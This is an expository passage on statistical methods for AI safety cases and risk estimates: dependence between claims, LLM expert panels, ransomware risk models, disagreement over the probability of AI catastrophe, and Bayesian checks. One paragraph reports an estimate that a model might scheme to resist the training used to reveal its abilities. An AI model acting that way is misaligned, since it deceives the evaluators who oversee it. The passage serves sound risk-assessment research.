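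Positive dependence makes a set of safeguards less reliable, but a chain of claims more reliable, than assuming independence would suggest. Two filters protect customers if either one works, so shared failures remove the benefit of having both. A chain of claims fails if any claim is false, so it is more likely to hold when the doubts overlap. Suppose all seven claims in a chain depend on the same team being properly staffed, and are either all true or all false. With 99.3% confidence in each claim, the overall confidence is 99.3%, rather than the 95% obtained by assuming independence.

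Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication is exactly right for the three claims about a new attack, because each step follows from the one before. With their supporting assumptions included, the claims have probabilities of 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 21.8%. The calculation is exact if the assessor estimated each probability assuming that the earlier steps had worked. But the result is the chance that every step meets its own deadline. Barrett and colleagues point out that a quick update to the safety case could leave more time for the shutdown, so the developer could miss one deadline and still finish within seven days.

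### Probabilities from a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain the probabilities in a safety case. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their 50 experts were copies of one language model, GPT-4o mini, with 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

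On 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. Its probabilities were also less extreme. Calibration alone is an incomplete test because a forecaster who gives every question the same probability is perfectly calibrated if that probability matches the share of events that happen.

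The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight published doubts about the cyber safety case was justified. For seven of them, including the doubt that developers would be reluctant to shut a system down, the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist the training used to reveal its abilities, was 19%. Over ten repetitions of the whole process, the standard deviation of the estimates for each doubt was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

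Barrett and colleagues regard this consistency as a benefit. It makes the estimates reproducible, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that 50 copies provide little more information than one. Giving more weight to stable answers does not solve this, because a stable answer can still be wrong.

The result of combining the eight estimates also depends heavily on the rule used. The chance that none of the doubts is justified is about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent, but 27% if they overlap as much as possible. Neither figure describes a finished safety case, because Barrett and colleagues expected a developer to resolve most of these doubts before relying on the case. But even a perfect panel would need to estimate how the doubts depend on one another as well as how likely each one is.

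### The case against numerical confidence

Some safety researchers think assessors should not calculate confidence in a safety case at all. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating it. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. Nine methods gave implausible results, and two of the other three had no published example that they could reproduce.

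In one test, a safety argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence strongly suggested that one of them had not been eliminated. The method still gave the argument a score of 0.765 out of 1, compared with 0.801 when all the evidence was favourable. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score fell to 0.079. An engineer could therefore make the same system look safe or unsafe by choosing how to list its hazards.

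Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing that 85% to 0.1% lowered the confidence in safety only to 86.4%, which is too high for an assessor who has almost no confidence that the list is complete.

Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the probabilities that the methods require, and little evidence that the results were accurate. The only empirical support came from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway warned that decision-makers can trust a result because it is a precise number, even when it deserves no more trust than a verbal judgement.

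Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this criticism. They no longer recommend either the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low confidence in large arguments and largely ignore how the argument works. Their newer method uses different formulas for different kinds of argument. The table shows the results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Formula | Relationship between the claims | Overall confidence |
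|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true; any dependence | at least 55% |
| Product | All must be true; independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | Each builds on the ones before; the second and third have conditional probabilities of 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Weighted average | Each covers a separate part of the risk, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Largest value | The strongest covers everything the others do | 90% |
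| Product of doubts | Each supports the conclusion in an independent way | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula, so the assessor has to justify the choice of formula as carefully as the numbers. Where the dependence is more complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertainties affect which others. For example, an error in a specification can make both the software and the test oracle wrong, so faulty software passes its tests. Unlike the formulas in the table, a network can represent this shared cause.

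Their main answer to Graydon and Holloway is that assessors should check an argument's logic before calculating anything. A claim with strong evidence against it would fail that check, so favourable evidence about 20 other hazards could not hide it. They also multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the hazard list is complete. In the example with the distrusted list, this gives 76.5% if the assessor is 85% sure the list is complete and practically zero if they do not trust it.

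This deals with the most extreme counterexamples, but it relies heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about each claim. If a team accepts a claim that deserves only 60% confidence, stronger claims can still keep the weighted average high enough to hide the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to such weak claims, which works only if someone looks at the individual figures as well as the average.

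The weighted average has a more basic flaw when an assessor applies it to hazards, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. In their example, the confidence is 90% for one hazard alone, 95% for another alone, and 80% for all other cases, including both together. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 90.5%. But if the system is safe only when all three claims are true, the overall confidence cannot coherently exceed 80%, the lowest of the three confidences. The average is a valid probability only if exactly one of the three situations will occur and the weights are their probabilities, but a system that stays in service for years may meet all three.

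Graydon and Holloway say they would change their minds given evidence that different assessors get similar results from the same argument, that different but equally good arguments for one system give similar results, and that systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's defence consists mainly of worked examples. They present the numbers as a supplement to expert review that can help developers decide where to focus their effort.

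The numbers are easier to defend in that role. In the argument about new cyberattacks, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 80% would increase the product from 21.8% to 36.3%, while raising confidence in the safety-case update from 81% to 95% would increase it only to 25.5%. Better detection would also reduce the sum of doubts more, so a developer could reasonably start with detection without trusting any of the overall figures.

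## Estimating risks that have no failure record

An assessor can check a risk estimate for the billing assistant by running more test conversations, but cannot run similar tests for an AI-caused catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such catastrophe has happened, and no one can stage one as a trial.

People state probabilities even for risks that have no failure record. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates cover different outcomes, since things could go very badly without human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reduced this ambiguity by describing several levels of harm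 and having 272 experts estimate how likely each was within five years.

Even with a clearer question, the assessor has no reference class, a set of comparable cases in which to count how often the event occurred. With a uniform prior, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. That chance is 17% if the assessor counts the four years since the release of ChatGPT, and 1.4% if the assessor counts the 70 years since the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Neither figure deserves much trust, because most of the systems in those years could not have caused a catastrophe.

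New data barely change the prior either, so assessors will report nearly the same number they started with. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, with the risk spread evenly over the years. A further decade without a catastrophe would shift the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only 1.014.

### A ransomware model step by step

Splitting an event into steps, some of which have records of their own, reduces reliance on a single overall guess. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers used this approach to estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failures that would have to combine to cause it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

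One of the nine models concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. These are the inputs for a world in which AI gives the attackers no real help:

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
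| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack has a 6.4% chance of succeeding, which is the product of the chances for each step, such as getting into the network and encrypting the files. Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million of damage a year.

Even in this well-documented area, much of the input is judgement. Murray and colleagues reached their estimate of ten gangs by starting with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware, and assuming that 200 of them were ten-person gangs. They then multiplied by 40% for the share that attack firms of this size, 40% for the share that both steal and encrypt data, and 29% for the share that break in through a software flaw. The annual damage would be about $10 million if the true number of gangs were 1,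 and about $410 million if it were 40.

The baseline can at least be compared with outside figures. The model implies about $2.1 million in ransom income per gang, which scales up to roughly $600 million a year for all ransomware criminals. A published estimate puts the total at $813 million.

No such comparison is available for the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues chose tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each input. A Bayesian network combines their answers, and the chance of success at each step depends on the previous step and on the benchmark score. In each of many runs, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values.

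With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely damage was $103 million a year, and the 5th to 95th percentile range was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With an AI that could solve the hardest of the chosen tasks, the most likely damage was $196 million, and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The closeness of $103 million to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

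These outputs came from five simulated experts, each the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions. Nine human experts also estimated the inputs for this one risk model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower, so the humans expected AI to increase the damage far more, in places by over ten times as much. The humans also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because quantities aren't capped at 1.

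Some results reflect the estimators more than the attackers. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the comparisons between risks can help set priorities.

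### What a more detailed network would need

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk models still lack. Most of these models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and there is seldom data on any of them.

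An alternative design includes both attacks and defences in the network and calculates the chance that harm exceeds a set threshold. But a yes-or-no outcome that depends on ten other yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Workshop participants doubted that the available evidence justified much more detail, since a complicated model can look precise while depending on poorly grounded guesses.

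### Experts who read the same evidence differently

An earlier SaferAI pilot shows where some of the disagreement comes from. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step, whether a criminal gang succeeds in creating malware. They told the experts that the gang had a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success if the gang had an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder.

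The experts worked in two separate groups. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group and then revised it. Seven people finished, and the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood the question. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the remaining five gave these answers:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
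| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion narrowed the spread of estimates within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that benchmark tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. A trial in which people attempt realistic attacks with and without AI might settle this disagreement, but more benchmark results of the same kind wouldn't.

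Five people are too few to measure how much experts disagree in general. But if the researchers had run only one group, its close agreement would have looked like evidence of accuracy.

### Specialists and trained forecasters

Disagreement is far wider about catastrophe itself. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

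In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) quotes 25% and 0.1% for the same two groups, apparently their estimates before the discussions. If so, the discussions narrowed the gap from a factor of 250 to about 170.

The groups disagreed partly about which reference class to use. Lohn recounts that the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics pointed out that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A few more years of data would not obviously resolve either difference.

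If one side had proved better at predicting AI, that might be a reason to trust it more. A larger tournament in 2022 gave researchers a chance to check. It asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that occurred:

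| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from separate benchmark forecasts made between 2021 and 2023.

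The four outcomes in the table all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as independent would overstate that evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

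The researchers also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks such as extinction. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks therefore gives little reason to prefer their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The tournament results support their argument, because two groups of careful people still differed by a factor of more than 150 after long discussion. A policymaker who picks one group's number is mostly choosing which group to believe.

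Jackson and colleagues, who favour quantitative models, concede that nobody can show a model of catastrophe is valid without outcomes to compare it with, and that the model's purpose is to help prevent those outcomes. Using language models as simulated experts adds another problem, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

Others accept that the evidence is poor but want a better way to express it. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

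His example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. A set of priors that allowed any number of stars on the hidden sides would give the same range, from 1/6 to 4/6.

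Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N). This gives 25% both for an expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 and for one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The probability alone doesn't show that the first expert claims to know the odds while the second knows almost nothing. It also doesn't show how easily the second expert's answer could change. If N rose from 0.003 to 0.009, the probability would fall to 10%.

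Combining experts is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for handling conflict:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's, which counts conflict as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
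| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's, which removes conflict and rescales the rest | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling, a kind of average | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. People who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so pooling, which Lohn recommends for shared evidence, is usually the better choice. He acknowledges that the variety of answers is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities. He recommends still asking experts for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

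Supporters of explicit probabilities give a different reply. They argue that anyone who makes a decision acts as if some probabilities were true and others false, and that stating those probabilities at least exposes them to criticism. Murray and colleagues make the second point about their ransomware model, arguing that experts can use published numbers to pinpoint where they disagree. The pilot, for example, traced the gap between its two groups to a specific question about what benchmarks measure.

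### A decision that depends on the number

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to hold back an AI model for six months while its developer builds better safeguards. The delay would cost $1 billion. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and the safeguards would halve its probability, p. On average, the delay is worth its cost if:

0.5 × p × $200 billion > $1 billion

The regulator should wait if p is above 1%. If p is 0.1%, the delay prevents an expected $100 million of damage, so the regulator should release the model. If p is 10%, the delay prevents an expected $10 billion, so the regulator should wait.

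A regulator who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can look for a measure that makes sense at both ends of the range. For example, monitoring that cost $50 million and halved the risk would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%. The regulator can adopt such a measure without settling the argument about p. But if the only choice is between release and delay, setting p aside doesn't help, and the regulator is likely to fall back on the default.

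If Lohn's method gave a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 10%, the regulator would see that the evidence is compatible with either action, but would still need a rule for choosing. Acting on Plausibility is cautious, but when little is known it can justify almost any precaution. For the expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, Plausibility is 99.7%, which would support spending nearly $100 billion on the safeguards, while Belief would support only $100 million.

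The argument that decisions imply probabilities is strongest here, because the regulator cannot avoid deciding. Releasing the model to save money makes sense only if p is below 1%, but the decision implies nothing more about p. The 1% threshold depends on guesses about the damage and the safeguards. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the threshold would be 0.1%. The regulator might also have reasons other than expected cost, such as a legal duty to prevent certain harms whatever the price.

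Even so, a threshold is easier to argue about than an exact probability. Rosenberg's two groups, at 20% and 0.12%, are on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, so the regulator would have to choose between them or combine their estimates. The ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. Both are above the threshold, so either would justify delay. If the delay cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and the decision would depend on which average the regulator used.

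A risk model built from scenarios can support a decision to delay release better than a decision to allow it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe noted that many such models may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they leave out most of the ways harm could occur. If the regulator trusts the inputs and the modelled scenarios alone add up to more than 1%, that is a reason to delay. A total of 0.1% is not a reason to release, since the omitted scenarios could add far more risk.

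## How assessors check a Bayesian analysis

An assessor can check a Bayesian analysis of a system under test at several points, whereas nobody can compare a forecast of AI catastrophe with a record of outcomes. The first check comes before any test results.

### Simulating results from the prior

In a prior predictive simulation, the assessor draws a failure probability from the prior, simulates a test campaign with it, and repeats this many times. The simulated failure counts show what the prior implies in terms an engineer can judge. For the billing assistant, the uniform prior makes every number of failures from 0 to 2,994 equally likely. About half of the simulated campaigns therefore have 1,500 or more failures, and only 0.4% have ten or fewer. An assessor who would be astonished by 1,500 failures may still use the uniform prior out of caution, but it does not describe their beliefs.

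The check is more useful for complicated models, whose priors are hard to picture. Models of grouped results often use the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of failure. A normal prior on the log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 gives a 65% chance that p is below 1% or above 99%, even though the prior looks vague. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) uses a standard deviation of 2.5 for the baseline log-odds that a pathologist detects a cell nucleus, which reduces the chance of such an extreme baseline to 7%.

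Plausible simulations don't prove that a prior is right. In the earlier example of expert judgements, the lognormal and gamma distributions differed sharply for failure probabilities below 1 in 100,000. But a campaign of 1,000 conversations would finish without a failure about 83% of the time under the lognormal and 82% under the gamma, so an assessor would not notice the difference from simulated campaigns of that length.

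### Testing the computation

A Beta posterior has an exact formula, but most hierarchical models need a program that draws samples from the posterior, and the program may contain errors. Simulation-based calibration tests it on problems with known answers:

1. Draw a "true" failure probability from the prior and simulate test results with it.
2. Run the program on those results and collect, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
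3. Count how many of the draws are below the true value, which gives a rank from 0 to 99.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely, because the true value and the posterior draws have the same distribution given the simulated results. With 1,000 repetitions sorted into ten equal bins, each bin should contain 100 ranks, give or take 20. If a bug makes the program count every test twice, the posterior in a large campaign is too narrow by a factor of 1.4, and the first and last bins each contain about 180 ranks. Too many ranks in the middle bins mean the posterior is too wide, and a slope in the counts across the bins means the estimates are biased.

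A program that ignores the test results and returns the prior passes this check, because the true value in each simulation also came from the prior. The assessor should therefore confirm separately that the posterior narrows as tests accumulate. The check also cannot reveal a wrong failure model, because the same model generated the simulated results. A program that assumes independent tests will pass even if the real assistant's failures come in long runs.

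Convergence diagnostics are used to check a particular run of the program. Most such programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a chain of draws, each starting from the previous one. The assessor therefore runs several chains from different starting points. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size, used earlier for grouped questions, here estimates how many independent draws would be as informative as the chains' draws. Many programs also count divergences, which occur when the sampler's steps are too large for a sharply curved part of the posterior. The sampler may have missed that part.

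Olayinka checked divergences, R-hat and effective sample size in a simulation study that fitted two models to 800 artificial datasets each. With the simpler model, 33 fits failed because of divergences alone, and all of them passed after a rerun. One fit of the other model kept failing even though it had no divergences. Its R-hat reached about 1.08, and its 20,000 draws were equivalent to only about 51 independent ones. With so few, an estimate of where the top 2.5% of the posterior begins depends on one or two draws. Olayinka reported the failure and left that dataset out of the results instead of generating a replacement. Replacing difficult datasets can make a method look better than it is, because the datasets that are hardest to fit may also be the ones on which it gives the worst answers.

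These diagnostics mostly compare the chains with one another. If the posterior has two separate peaks and every chain starts near the same one, the diagnostics can look perfect even though the chains have missed the other peak. Even a run that has converged gives little information about very small probabilities. If the posterior probability that the assistant breaks its reliability bound is 1 in 10,000, a run with 4,000 independent draws has a 67% chance of containing no such case.

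### Comparing predictions with the data

Once the computation works, the assessor can run a posterior predictive check, which tests whether the fitted model would produce data like the real data. Suppose a reading benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a language model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The binomial model treats the answers as i.i.d. and gives a 95% credible interval of about 80% ± 2.5 points for the language model's accuracy.

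To check the binomial model, the assessor draws a failure probability from the posterior, simulates 1,000 new answers, and repeats this many times. The assessor then compares the simulated benchmarks with the real one on a feature that dependence would affect, such as the number of wrong answers per passage. The last two columns give averages over the simulations.

| Wrong answers in a passage | Passages in the real data | Binomial model | Beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3 |
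|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 11 | 40 |
| 1 to 4 | 42 | 86 | 44 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 3 | 16 |

The real data have 41 passages without a wrong answer, but only about one binomial simulation in 100 has 20 or more, so the binomial model clearly fails. The beta-binomial model fits well, and it widens the interval for accuracy to about ± 4.8 points because the 1,000 questions carry only about as much information as 270 independent ones.

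The result of the check depends on which feature the assessor compares. If the assessor had compared only the total number of wrong answers, the binomial model would have passed, because a model fitted to that total reproduces it in simulations.

Posterior predictive checks are weakest when no test has failed, which is the result safety assessors most want to see, because such a record has few features to compare with a model's predictions. After 2,994 clean conversations, the i.i.d. model with a uniform prior gives a probability of about one half to another clean record of the same length, so it passes the check. A model in which all the results are perfectly correlated also passes, although the two models can lead to very different confidence in the assistant.

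### What a single Beta distribution can miss

The beta-binomial model can fail too, because it assumes that one Beta distribution describes how failure probabilities vary between questions. Suppose an assistant fails 1% of the time on nine-tenths of its questions and 50% of the time on the rest. A Beta distribution can match both the mean (5.9%) and the variance of these failure probabilities. If a randomly chosen question is asked ten times, the chance of ten successes is 81% for the assistant and 80% under the Beta distribution. If it is asked 100 times, the chances of 100 successes are 33% and 66%.

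With only two attempts at each question, no number of questions could reveal this error, because the results depend only on the average and the variance. In general, m attempts per question give information about only the first m moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵐ).

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allowed for such cases by fitting mixtures of up to four Beta distributions. They had 104 sets of results, each from one language model on one benchmark, with 80 attempts at every question. They chose the number of distributions using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A single Beta distribution scored best in 95% of the fits.

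That figure overstates how safe it is to use a single Beta distribution, because 100 of the 104 sets came from benchmarks with only 30 to 53 questions. The other four covered 3,600 graduate-level questions. With five attempts per question, the criterion selected one Beta distribution every time, but with 35 or more attempts it selected at least two in 75% of the fits. The questions were the same throughout, so the criterion selected one distribution at five attempts because there was too little data.

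In this case the simpler model caused little error. Tironi and colleagues used five attempts at each of the 3,600 questions to estimate the chance that 60 attempts would all succeed, and their average error was 1.8 percentage points. Raising each question's observed success rate to the 60th power gave an error of 14.5 points. When they had 40 attempts per question and could also use mixtures, their error fell to 0.2 points. But the example of the two kinds of question shows that the error can be large, so an assessor who needs to predict long runs of success should make many attempts on at least some questions.

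### Choosing between models in a biology trial

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, which favours the model. Cross-validation avoids this by predicting each result from a model fitted to the others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used cross-validation to choose among four Bayesian models.

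Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks related to producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use both the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with language models and five without completed the three core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the researchers later fitted statistical models that combined results from all five tasks.

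Two of the models included differences in skill between participants, and two did not. Within each pair, one estimated the effect of language models separately for each task, while the other used partial pooling across tasks. The cross-validation score is the sum of the log probabilities that a model assigned to the omitted results, so a score closer to zero is better.

| | Tasks separate | Tasks pooled |
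|---|---|---|
| No differences in skill | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| Differences in skill | −310.8 | −309.0 |

Including skill clearly improved the predictions, raising the typical probability given to the observed result from about 62% to 67%, averaged over the 765 results. Pooling the tasks improved the score by only about 2, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 4 as small. Hong and colleagues chose the model that included both skill and pooling. They ran four chains of 2,000 steps, discarded the first half of each, and checked R-hat and plots of the chains for signs that they had not converged.

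For the three core tasks, the chosen statistical model estimated that language models multiplied the completion rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw completion rate was lower with language models, with a ratio of 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from the five individual tasks, and the group with language models had the higher success rate in four of those five tasks. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

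The four models differed on individual tasks but gave broadly similar pooled effects. This agreement makes the pooled estimate more credible, but only against the alternatives Hong and colleagues tried. They also did this analysis after the planned one had found no significant difference. The cross-validation omitted one result at a time, so it tested predictions for people whose other results were in the data. To test the estimate for a new task, they would have to omit a whole task at a time, and even that would be a weak test with only five tasks.

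### Changing the prior and the structure

A sensitivity analysis can change any assumption in the model, not just the prior, and the other assumptions can matter more.

Olayinka's study estimated how often a fixed AI system would agree with a future pathologist about 1,144 possible cell nuclei in tissue images from five patients. Five readers had examined the images twice, first without help and later with suggestions from a different algorithm. Across readers, raw agreement with the fixed system was 54.7% in both conditions.

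Changing the prior hardly mattered. Four alternatives gave estimates between 57.6% and 58.1% for agreement with an unaided reader. Changing the structure mattered much more:

| Change | Estimated agreement with an unaided reader |
|---|---|
| Model based on the readers' answers alone | 52.8% |
| Model in which the AI and the readers find the same nuclei easy or hard | 57.9% |
| Second model, leaving out one patient at a time | 49.9% to 64.6% |
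| First model, adding dependence between the AI and the readers | 42.0% to 62.9% |

The 95% credible intervals of the first two models run from 52.2% to 53.5% and from 56.7% to 59.1%, so they do not overlap. Each interval is narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. Someone who saw only one interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

The estimated difference between the two conditions was far more stable, staying within about 1.1 percentage points of zero under all these changes. But in about 20% of the cases where a reader judged the same nucleus twice, the reader agreed with the AI one time and disagreed the other. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average because 515 went in one direction and 503 in the other.

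A range from a sensitivity analysis is not a credible interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the alternative assumptions. The range also depends on how far the assessor varies each assumption. In the last row of the table, the added dependence changed the odds that a reader would detect a nucleus the AI had detected, multiplying them by a factor between 0.14 and 7.4. Limiting the factor to between 0.37 and 2.7 would have narrowed the range to 47.0% to 58.5%. The range omits alternatives that nobody thought of, which is one reason for outside reviewers to examine a safety case.

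### Coverage against known truths

A 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average if the true values come from the prior and the failure model is correct. To test the interval when these conditions don't hold, an assessor can simulate data from other known true values and measure how often the interval contains them, as Bowyer and colleagues did for small benchmarks.

Olayinka's 800 artificial datasets served this purpose, with 100 for each of eight ways in which the models could be wrong. Olayinka generated the datasets before fitting any model and withheld the true values from the fitting program. In five of the eight scenarios, the model based on the readers alone had at most 3% coverage for agreement with an unaided reader. The other model had at least 93% coverage in six scenarios.

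Both models failed when the dependence between the AI and the readers differed between the two conditions. The true difference in agreement was 2.75 percentage points, but the models' average estimates were only about 0.3 and 0.5 points, and none of their intervals contained the true difference. A real difference of nearly three points could therefore have produced the study's main finding, the near-zero estimate that Olayinka obtained from the real data. When the analysis allowed for a wide range of dependence, the resulting range contained the true difference in 94% of these datasets.

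Coverage can also look better than it is if the reference values are not independent of the data used to compute the intervals. Tironi and colleagues compared 60 intervals, each based on five of the 80 attempts per question, with estimates from all 80, and every interval contained its reference value. This was to be expected because the references came from the same 30 questions and included those five attempts, while the intervals also allowed for uncertainty about which questions were in the benchmark. The result therefore does not show that the intervals would contain the values for a new set of questions 95% of the time.

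The widest set of simulations comes from evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested its intervals on artificial scores with many different distributions, including difficult cases where most scores were zero. Other tests drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's average as the true value. Arawjo recorded coverage in the worst scenario as well as the average, because a good average can hide cases where a method fails badly.

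Methods that work separately can fail when a program combines them, so Arawjo also tested the whole package. The test ran 100 repetitions of each of 7,176 combinations of sample size, score type and other settings. Overall coverage was close to 95%. But with only 100 repetitions, the estimated coverage for a single combination has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate shortfall.

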